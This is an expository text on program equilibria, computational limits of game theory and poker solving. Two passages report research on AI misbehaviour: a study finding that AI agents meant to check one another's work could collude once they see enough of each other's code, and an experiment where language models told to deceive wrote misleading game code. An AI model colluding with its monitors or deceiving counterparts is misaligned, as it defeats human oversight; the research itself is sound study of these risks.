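Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect against CUPOD and CUPOD would cooperate, but couldn't prove it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns FairBot into CUPOD and every proof into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

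Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with the proof checker Lean. They also corrected a mistake in the earlier paper, by Critch and colleagues, about a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects". This program defects against everyone, but Critch and colleagues had written that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. A proof that the program defects would also prove the statement, because it would show that "I cooperate" is false, and proving the statement makes the program defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof that the program defects therefore exists.

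FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have got 4 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. If the other program searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the search would fail, which requires a stronger proof system. Duclaux and colleagues find that when the programs can check only proofs of limited length, whether PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, or even with its own copy, depends on an open question about how long such proofs have to be.

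### Copying a simulated move

Another way to find out what a program will do is to run it. But if two programs always run each other, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with a small probability *e*. Otherwise, it passes its own code to the other program, runs that program, and copies the result.

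When two copies of the program meet, the chain of simulations ends at each step with probability *e*. If *e* is 0.1, the chain takes ten runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

Suppose one owner instead submits a program that cooperates with probability *p*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*p*, and the owner who deviated gets

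1 − *p* + 3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*p*] = 1 + 3*e* + *p*(2 − 3*e*).

This payoff rises with *p* whenever *e* is below 2/3, so full cooperation is the best reply. If *e* is 0.1, a program earns 1.3 by always defecting and 3 by always cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with a defector, and its average payoff against one is 1 − *e*.

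Oesterheld's 2022 paper proves that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another. FairBot can reason that if it cooperates, the simulating program will too, and Löb's theorem does the rest. PrudentBot has to accept that the simulating program defects against a defector with probability 1 − *e* and not with certainty. This table shows what the program in each row earns if *e* is 0.1 and nothing limits the length of proofs:

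| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Simulating program | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Simulating program | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

### What simulation can and cannot support

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. Simulation only requires running it. But Oesterheld's original program doesn't work well with three or more players. A program that simulates two others starts 2 − 2*e* new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. For small *e*, the number of simulations can therefore grow without end.

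In Cooper and colleagues' version, each program first draws a random number that determines how many levels of simulation it will run. It then gives the programs it simulates random numbers that make them run fewer levels, so the process always ends. If all the programs can also read the same sequence of random numbers, they can support every payoff in Tennenholtz's folk theorem except those that leave some player with no more than the others could hold it to. They can also support some payoffs that require players to coordinate their random choices.

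Simulation can support fewer outcomes when the players don't share random numbers. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. If one pirate defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs can each detect this in their simulations, but only independently and at most 3/4 of the time. They both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 averages 3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10 = 13. Overall, pirate 1 averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two respond by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions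 about when the programs stop, programs that learn about each other only through simulation can't keep all three pirates cooperating. With shared random numbers, the other two can react on the same occasions, and cooperation is an equilibrium.

Simulating programs can support the same range of payoffs with or without shared random numbers when each player's action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 is such a game, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3.

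One simulation may not be enough to catch a program that cheats at random. In one trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it, doubled, to player 2, who can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4. If player 2's program keeps everything a quarter of the time, it earns an average of $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always returning $4. If player 1's program instead requires two independent simulations to return $4, player 2's program earns only about $1.69. Cooper and colleagues use this example to show that taking several samples can support equilibria that their main programs can't.

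### Seeing only part of the code

Owners rarely let others read all of their program's code, so Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that receive only a signal about which program they face. They prove that reading code makes no difference if each owner can always swap in a program that produces the same signal but takes whatever action the owner prefers. Owners can do this if, for example, they can publish one program and secretly run another. Equilibria without randomising then produce only the outcomes that such equilibria produce in the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect.

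Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria between this extreme and full transparency for a library of eight programs, including FairBot, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. Each program cooperated only if its probability of facing a program it would cooperate with was at least equal to a set level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, but an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared at 48%. When they simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, every population with transparency of at least 48% ended up cooperating.

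With a signal based on how programs behave, the threshold was 14% for a caution of 0.5, and programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency. These figures depend on the choice of programs, and on how Duclaux and colleagues treated a few match-ups whose results rest on the open question about proof length. If they had treated these match-ups the opposite way, full cooperation would still appear at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work. Mutual cooperation between such agents would mean collusion, so the thresholds are a reason to limit what they can learn about each other.

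### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write the programs for such games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tests whether models understand strategic code. The models had to predict from the code alone whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. The models did worse on programs that randomise.

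Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a game. The models then saw the opponent's program and the results, and wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. Some models were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the models told to deceive often wrote code meant to mislead, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents.

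The programs used the opponent's code most in the first version and much less in later ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. Since the programs played ten rounds, they could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models would find FairBot or a similar program for a single round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which learning agents that could see each other's workings failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

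*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes a method that puts the opponents' programs in a language model's prompt and asks the model to write a best response. Because the model reads the code before the game, the program it writes needn't read anything during play. This helps an owner who moves last, but it can't produce two programs that each respond to the other.

### Bargaining over the equilibrium

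The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible in equilibrium but doesn't determine how the players divide the gains. In a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's expected payoff can be anything from 1 to 3⅔. Player 1 gets 3⅔ only if player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates a third of the time, which leaves player 2 with 1. Both owners prefer many of these equilibria to mutual defection, but they rank them differently.

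Suppose each owner can submit a demanding program or an accommodating one. The demanding program cooperates half the time with a program that always cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The accommodating program accepts those terms if the other insists on them, and two accommodating programs simply cooperate. The owners then face this game:

| | Owner 2 accommodates | Owner 2 demands |
|---|---|---|
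| Owner 1 accommodates | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| Owner 1 demands | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each owner wants to demand if the other accommodates, and to accommodate if the other demands. In the equilibrium that treats the owners alike, each demands half the time, so both demand in a quarter of cases. Each owner averages 2.25, although they could have had 3 each.

This problem remains even if both programs can read the other's demand perfectly. A program that adjusts to what it reads encourages the other owner to demand more, so each owner has a reason to submit one that doesn't adjust. An owner could insist on equal terms and defect against anyone who asks for more, but, as with the agents splitting $100, this works only if the other owner sees this choice in time to back down. In less symmetrical games, the owners may also disagree about which terms are equal.

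Programs could include a list of fallback offers, each a little worse for both sides than the one before, so that two owners with different ideas of fairness would still reach a deal. But an owner who expects the other to back down has little reason to include such a list. Owners may also have private information that doesn't appear in their code, such as what a deal is worth to them. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends simulation-based programs to this case by letting the programs reveal it conditionally.

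### Whether the standard model leaves something out

A program game is an ordinary game whose strategies are programs, so standard game theory applies to it and its equilibria are Nash equilibria. A modeller who uses the four-cell payoff table to predict that two FairBots will defect has analysed the wrong game, because the table omits the programs' ability to read each other's code.

That information is hard to add to the original table. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that standard models let players move simultaneously or in sequence, so at most one of two players can respond to the other's move. Each FairBot's action depends on the other's, which no order of moves can represent. The modeller therefore has to treat the programs' owners as the players and their choice of program as the move.

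The standard model also assumes somebody can fill in the payoff table. This is easy when the strategies are "cooperate" and "defect", but working out what two programs will do can be a research problem even when every line of code is public. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to say designers are in equilibrium if they can't foresee the result of a single game between their programs. Even in Duclaux and colleagues' library of eight short programs, the results of two match-ups remain unknown.

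## Allowing for limited computation

Choosing a strategy can be hard even when the payoffs are easy to work out. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, once both players have fixed their plans, a program can find the payoffs by playing out the rounds and adding up the results. But a plan has to specify a move after every possible sequence of the other player's moves. Halpern, in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, counts 2^(2ⁿ − 1) such plans for a game of *n* rounds. That is 128 plans for three rounds, and for ten rounds the count has 308 digits.

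The number of plans doesn't matter if the game has a shortcut. Here the shortcut is backward induction, which starts from the tenth round and leads to defection in every round. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Some kinds of game are tractable in this sense, and others probably aren't.

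### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose a security robot can guard one of two warehouses, with goods worth 3 in the first and 1 in the second. A thief empties whichever warehouse it chooses unless the robot is there. If the robot guards the first with probability *p*, it loses 3(1 − *p*) on average when the thief goes to the first and *p* when the thief goes to the second. It therefore needs the smallest number *L* for which some *p* satisfies

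*L* ≥ 3(1 − *p*) and *L* ≥ *p*.

The solution is *p* = 3/4, which gives *L* = 3/4. The robot then loses at most 3/4 on average whatever the thief does, so it doesn't have to predict the thief. The thief can guarantee itself an average of 3/4 by going to the richer warehouse a quarter of the time, so the two plans form an equilibrium.

Every two-player zero-sum game with a payoff table reduces to linear programming, which means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Polynomial-time algorithms for this have existed since Leonid Khachiyan's work in 1979. But Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic steps they took could grow with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026 OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes that dependence. For a game, the number of steps now has a limit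 that depends only on how many actions each player has.

OpenAI also proved that the textbook version of the simplex method, a popular way of solving linear programs, can't always finish in polynomial time. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the smallest known bad case has about 10^(10^19) dimensions and working software differs from the textbook version.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reports another new polynomial-time algorithm, for zero-sum games in which play moves from position to position, partly by chance, and both players see everything. In early October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) had listed a slower, quasi-polynomial algorithm for such games. Its running time grows roughly like *n* raised to a power of log *n*, faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

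These algorithms still have to go through the whole table or list of positions. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but no computer could store a list of every chess position. Poker programs have the same problem, so they compute approximate strategies.

### Finding an equilibrium in other games

When the players' interests only partly conflict, planning for the worst case is not enough, because the other player may not want to cause it. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can choose their actions at random. His proof does not provide a fast way to find one.

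The usual standard of difficulty is NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, but nobody had proved this by November 2026, when *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) listed it among the problems that AI had not solved.

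The problem of finding any one equilibrium of a game doesn't fit the definition of NP-completeness well, because a game always has an equilibrium, while a logical formula may have no solution. Halpern notes that if the problem were NP-complete, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of this, which most researchers doubt.

PPAD is the class that fits. Imagine a building in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit, both one-way, and you start in a room that has only an exit. If you keep walking, you will reach a room with no exit, because the number of rooms is finite and you can't enter a room twice when you have already used its only entrance. But if room numbers are 100 bits long, you may have to walk through 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every building. PPAD contains the problems that a computer can translate efficiently into this one.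 A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every problem in the class can be translated efficiently into it.

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to games with two players. The result also limits learning, because if programs following some fast learning rule always settled into an equilibrium quickly, anyone could find equilibria quickly by simulating them.

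Finding a good equilibrium is harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed that deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives every player a payoff of at least *r* is NP-complete, but that the same question is tractable for correlated equilibria. In these, a trusted device picks a combination of actions at random and shows each player only its own action, and no player gains by choosing a different one.

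In the bargaining game between owners who submit demanding or accommodating programs, such a device can give both owners a higher average payoff than mixing independently. Two accommodating owners get 3 each, two demanding ones get 1 each, and a demanding owner gets 3.5 from an accommodating one, who gets 1.5. Suppose the device chooses with equal probability between both accommodating, only owner 1 demanding, and only owner 2 demanding. An owner told to accommodate knows that the other is equally likely to have either instruction. Accommodating then yields an average of (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25 and demanding yields (3.5 + 1)/2 = 2.25, so the owner has no reason to disobey. An owner told to demand knows that the other will accommodate, and prefers 3.5 to 3. Each owner averages about 2.67, compared with 2.25 when they mix independently. A program can find the best device by linear programming, because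 the conditions that ensure no owner gains by disobeying are linear in the probabilities.

A modeller might settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies. As *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts, finding one is still PPAD-hard if ε has to shrink polynomially as the game grows. For a fixed ε, a quasi-polynomial algorithm can find one in any two-player game. Every such game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses at random from a short list of actions. The length of the list grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions available, so the algorithm can try every pair of lists.

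### What the results of 2026 change

Some of the evidence that equilibria are hard to find rested on the exponential time hypothesis. It held that solving an *n*-variable formula in 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables per clause, takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above 0. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) describe an algorithm whose exponent is proportional to *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), which is eventually smaller than any fixed multiple of *n*. They point out that results derived from the hypothesis may still be true.

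One such result was that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium with close to the best total payoff. The proof converts any such algorithm into one for SAT with an exponent of roughly √*n*. This SAT algorithm would still be far faster than the new one, so the case against a polynomial-time method is now weaker but still strong.

The main hardness result for approximate equilibria of any quality assumes that following the line of rooms takes close to exponential time. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't contradict this assumption, which allows for savings as small as the algorithm's. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) that PPAD also has a complete problem in which it is enough for nearly all players to have almost no reason to switch. If that problem takes exponential time, the quasi-polynomial algorithm for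 two players is essentially the best possible. OpenAI's October collection includes a theorem of this type for PPAD.

So the 2026 results make zero-sum games easier in theory and leave general games about as hard as before. The refutation of the hypothesis doesn't help any actual agent either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

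All these hardness results concern the worst case. Many games that people care about are small or have a convenient structure, and older methods such as the Lemke–Howson algorithm often solve them quickly. But the results mean that a modeller can't always assume that the agents in a large game have found an equilibrium.

### When the auctioneer can't compute the best outcome

In the generalised Vickrey auction, each bidder pays for the value their presence takes from others. This makes honesty a dominant strategy only if the auctioneer finds the best allocation, which is NP-hard when bidders can bid on combinations of items. Bidders may also find it impossible to describe their preferences, since 30 items form more than a billion combinations.

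An auctioneer with limited computation could use a quick approximation, but Halpern reports a finding by Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen that honest bidding may then no longer be a dominant strategy. Suppose bidder 1 values items A and B together at 10, bidder 2 values A at 6, and bidder 3 values B at 6. The best allocation gives the items to bidders 2 and 3, but a program that always accepts the highest remaining bid gives both to bidder 1. Without bidder 1, the others would have received a total value of 12, so under the usual formula bidder 1 pays 12 for a pair it values at 10. Bidder 1 would do better by bidding 5 and losing.

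### Why no program can predict every opponent

Some tasks are impossible for a program however much time it has. Suppose a program called Predictor could read any opponent's code and always work out, in finite time, what the opponent would choose against it in matching pennies. Predictor wants to match, so it would win every time. But an opponent could do the following:

1. Run a copy of Predictor on the opponent's own code, to find out whether Predictor will choose Heads or Tails.
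2. Choose the other side.

Predictor then fails to match this opponent, so no such program can exist. Alan Turing used the same kind of diagonal argument in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

In "Modeling Rational Players" (1987), Ken Binmore concluded that if players are machines, none can be perfectly rational in the sense of correctly predicting every possible opponent and responding optimally. In 1990, Luca Anderlini analysed machines that receive each other's code and similarly concluded that no machine can choose a best response to every opponent.

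The argument requires an opponent with enough time to run Predictor. If every opponent stops within a million steps, a program with somewhat more time can simulate any of them, but they can't simulate it. Two programs can't both have this advantage over each other. A program can also work without predicting every opponent. FairBot, for example, defects against any program whose cooperation it can't prove.

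### Learning to predict

Players who meet repeatedly might learn to predict each other without reading any code. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that this works if both players best-respond to their beliefs and those beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning, in the simplest case, that each player gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Their forecasts then become accurate, and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game.

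It is hard to ensure that beliefs contain a grain of truth. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies gives some probability to every deterministic strategy that a program could follow. It will eventually learn to predict and match any opponent that uses one. If a program could compute the matcher's own choices, another program could always do the opposite. The matcher would have to learn to match this opponent too, which is impossible. So no program can compute the matcher's strategy. If the other player forms its beliefs in the same way, each player's strategy lies outside the set that the other considers possible.

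John Nachbar proved more general results of this kind in 1997. He showed that if players' beliefs cover a reasonable variety of strategies, those beliefs tend to leave out the strategies that are optimal given them.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that unlimited computing power doesn't remove the problem. In a simple version of their setting, two players play matching pennies with payoffs that differ slightly from the standard ones by random amounts, which are drawn once and hidden from the other player. The only equilibrium is mixed, but a player who maximises is willing to randomise only when exactly indifferent between the two actions. If player 1's forecast of player 2 is even slightly off, player 1 strictly prefers one action and plays it for certain, so player 2 is badly wrong to forecast that each action has a probability of about one half. Foster and Young prove that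 at least one player almost surely fails to learn to predict the other. In Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies, by contrast, the hidden payoff differences vary from one occasion to the next, so the actions occur in the equilibrium proportions without anyone randomising.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid the diagonal argument. They imagine an oracle, a device that answers questions no program could answer. A program can ask it whether another program will output 1 with probability above *p*, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle replies yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle can answer at random.

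A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. A definite yes would make it output 0 and a definite no would make it output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that consistent answers of this kind exist for all programs at once. They also show that players who use the oracle to find the action with the highest expected payoff play a Nash equilibrium.

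The same device can supply a grain of truth. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy. The class also contains the best responses of players who think any strategy in it is possible, so the players' beliefs now include the strategies they actually use. The players needn't know which game they are in, as long as it belongs to a class they could in principle list. In unknown games, they come close to equilibrium if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, according to how likely they think it is, and act on it for a while.

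"Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though no program can always tell when this has happened. Wyeth and colleagues show that mutual prediction is logically consistent, but their method is limit-computable, so an agent that has to act by a deadline can't rely on it.

### Counting to the last round

A finite automaton is a simple model of a player with limited memory. It has a fixed number of states, each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state. Tit for tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, also needs two.

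Suppose two grim triggers play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They cooperate throughout and get 300 each. Either player would get 301 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, when its partner can no longer punish it. But a machine needs at least 100 states to do this. Its partner cooperates until the machine defects, so if the machine returns to an earlier state before defecting, it repeats the same cooperative moves and never defects. A machine with 99 states must first defect by round 99 if it defects at all, which earns it at most 98 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 299. If neither player can have more than 99 states, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

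Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation is possible even when the machines have more states than rounds. In Halpern's summary, if the number of states is between *n*^(1/*k*) and *n*^*k*, some equilibrium gives each player more than 3 − 1/*k* per round on average. The players can achieve this by starting with a long, complicated sequence of moves and punishing any mistake. Following the sequence uses up the states a player would need to count rounds.

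Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later showed that if both machines have at least 2^(*n* − 1) states, the players defect in every round of any equilibrium. For 100 rounds this threshold is 2⁹⁹ states, and a program can have that many with 99 bits of memory, which fit in 13 bytes. The comparison is rough, because a short program can't follow every rule that such an automaton could. Memory limits are therefore a poor explanation for any cooperation between ordinary programs over 100 rounds.

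In Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 model, players prefer machines with fewer states, but the number of states has no limit. They repeat the game forever and care first about their average payoff, so size matters only between machines that earn the same. Two tit-for-tat machines are no longer in equilibrium, because neither ever uses its defecting state. Each player would rather switch to a smaller machine that always cooperates, which the other player could then exploit.

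Players can avoid this by using the defecting state at the start. Suppose each machine begins by defecting, switches to cooperation only after the other defects, and returns to defection if the other defects again. Two such machines defect once and then cooperate forever, for an average payoff of 3. Against this partner, a one-state machine that always cooperates gets 0 and one that always defects averages 2.5, so neither player can switch to a one-state machine without lowering its payoff.

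### Putting a price on computation

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass extend this idea to programs of any kind. In the games in their *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program. Payoffs can depend both on what the players do and on the machine's complexity, such as how long it runs on its input.

Their first example has only one player, who sees a number and has to say whether it is prime. Under standard game theory, the player should give the correct answer, however long the number is. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) adds the option of passing for a sure $1. If a right answer pays $2 and a wrong one costs $1,000, always guessing "not prime" for odd 22-digit numbers loses about $38 on average, because about 4% of them are prime.

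Now suppose the player's only method is to try every odd divisor up to the number's square root, and that a billion divisions cost 1 cent. A 20-digit prime takes up to 5 billion divisions, or 5 cents, so the player should finish the test and collect the $2. A 24-digit prime takes up to 500 billion, or $5, so on a number of that size the player should try only the smaller divisors and pass if none of them works. The payoffs for answering are the same in both cases, but the best behaviour is different, and it would change again if the player had one of the much faster primality tests that now exist. The modeller therefore has to know which algorithms are available as well as what the player wants.

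A two-player game can lose all its equilibria if computation reduces the players' utility. Suppose that winning at rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and randomising carries a penalty of 0.01. If a player randomises, at least one of the actions in the mix does at least as well against the opponent as the mix itself. Choosing that action directly avoids the penalty, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if neither player randomises, at least one of them isn't winning and could win by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the penalty.

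The practical effect is limited. If both players still choose each action a third of the time, neither can gain more than 0.01 by no longer randomising. An owner can also choose at random which of three deterministic programs to install, so that the program doesn't have to randomise while it runs. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, such as when randomising doesn't reduce a player's utility.

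The revelation principle, which lets a designer replace any set of rules with one under which participants report their private information honestly, also fails in general when computation lowers a player's utility. A bidder who could have bid on one obvious bundle may instead have to work out how much it values each of a billion bundles. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) also applies the approach to cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If keeping count of the rounds lowers a player's utility by more than the 1 unit gained by defecting in the last round, tit for tat is a best response to tit for tat. This is a plausible account of people who don't bother to keep count, but a computer can keep count with almost no computation.

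### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian offered a standard for agents with limited resources in "Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" (1995). A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine achieves a higher expected utility in the same environment. In symbols, the program *l** maximises

*V*(*l*, *M*, *E*, *U*)

over all programs *l* that the machine *M* can run, where *V* is the expected value of the utility function *U* in the environment *E*.

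Suppose a trading program has one second to respond to each offer. One method takes half a second and earns $80 on average. A more thorough method would earn $100 but takes three seconds, so it misses every deadline and earns nothing. On a machine four times as fast, the thorough method would finish in three-quarters of a second and be the better choice. The best program therefore depends on the machine's speed, even when the owner's payoff function stays the same. The simulated bird that found more worms when its reward included novelty also had limited computation, and it did better with a program that would seem worse if we ignored those limits.

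Under this standard, the program doesn't have to deliberate about how long to think, but its designer has the hard problem of finding it among all the programs the machine could run. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, which only requires a program to match the best one when its own machine is made faster by some constant factor.

In a game, each owner's bounded-optimal program depends on which programs the other owners install, because those programs are part of its environment. If every machine has finite memory and a fixed deadline, each owner has a finite number of programs to choose from. By Nash's theorem, the owners' game then has an equilibrium, provided that they can randomise freely over their choice of program. The diagonal argument causes no contradiction here, because none of these programs has to predict every other. Finding the equilibrium is still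 difficult for the owners.

### Whether people and programs have the same limits

When a game is hard enough, programs and people both run into limits on computation. Neither can list every position in chess, and there is no good reason to think that a human brain can do what no program can. In such games, a modeller can learn what an agent is trying to achieve from its written payoff function but may be able to predict little about what it will do.

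If a program that maximises its written payoffs departs from best response in a small game, limited computation is unlikely to be the reason, and it is a much weaker explanation than it would be for a person. People cooperate in a four-cell Prisoner's Dilemma and choose numbers well above the equilibrium in the beauty contest, but a computer can work out both equilibria almost instantly.

An experimenter can also change a program's time limit, memory or the charge for each computing step while holding everything else fixed, which is hard to do with a person. The modeller can therefore specify a bounded program's machine, deadline and algorithm along with the payoffs, and use all four to predict its behaviour.

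## Checking the model against programs with explicit objectives

Researchers have found that game theory predicts the behaviour of programs with known payoffs very well in some games and badly in others.

### How to measure the fit

Exploitability is how much more a perfect opponent could gain against a strategy than against equilibrium play. In equilibrium, the security robot with warehouses worth 3 and 1 guards the richer one with probability 3/4 and loses 0.75 on average. Suppose its code guards the richer one with probability 0.6. A thief who knows this will always go to the richer warehouse and take 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average, so the robot's exploitability is 1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45.

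A thief who plays the equilibrium strategy goes to the richer warehouse a quarter of the time. Against the faulty robot, the thief takes ¼ × 1.2 + ¾ × 0.6 = 0.75 on average, the same as against a perfect one. Even a very long match against such a thief would therefore not reveal the fault.

Exploitability is most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium has the same value. In other games, a modeller can calculate how much each program would gain by switching to a best response against the programs it meets. If none would gain, the programs are in an equilibrium, though perhaps not the one the modeller predicted.

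The modeller should also test a simpler rule. An equilibrium model of prices adds little if last year's average predicts them just as well.

### Solving limit hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that the game can reach about 3 × 10¹⁷ different states. Players can't see each other's cards, so many of these states look the same to them, which leaves about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Treating equivalent hands as one reduces this to 1.4 × 10¹³.

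Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy called Cepheus by having an algorithm play against itself. For each action at each decision point, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by always taking that action. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Suppose the security robot learned this way. If it guards the poorer warehouse and the thief empties the richer one, it adds 3 to the total for guarding the richer one. If it guards the richer warehouse and the thief empties the poorer one, it adds 1 to the total for guarding the poorer one. With totals of 3 and 1, it guards the richer warehouse three-quarters of the time, which happens to be the equilibrium. The version used for poker, CFR+, also resets negative totals to zero, so it quickly returns to an action that starts to do well.

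The computation went through the whole game 1,579 times and took 68.5 days on 200 computers. A perfect opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against the resulting strategy. A player who folded every hand could lose 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

To show how small this is, Bowling and colleagues imagine a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the standard deviation of the lifetime average is 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. At 95% confidence, the opponent could detect only an advantage of more than 1.64 times that, or about 1.05 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Even a lifetime of perfect play would therefore not be expected to show that Cepheus falls short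 of equilibrium.

People do much worse. Visitors to a website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 who had played at least 500 hands, ranked them by their results in half their hands, and measured their losses in the other half. The best fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while professionals commonly aim to win 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker opponent.

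Cepheus plays the equilibrium because its designers built it to, so it shows that a program can fit the theory and not that programs generally do. Earlier poker programs, which their designers entered in competitions, are a better test of that. This table gives their losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

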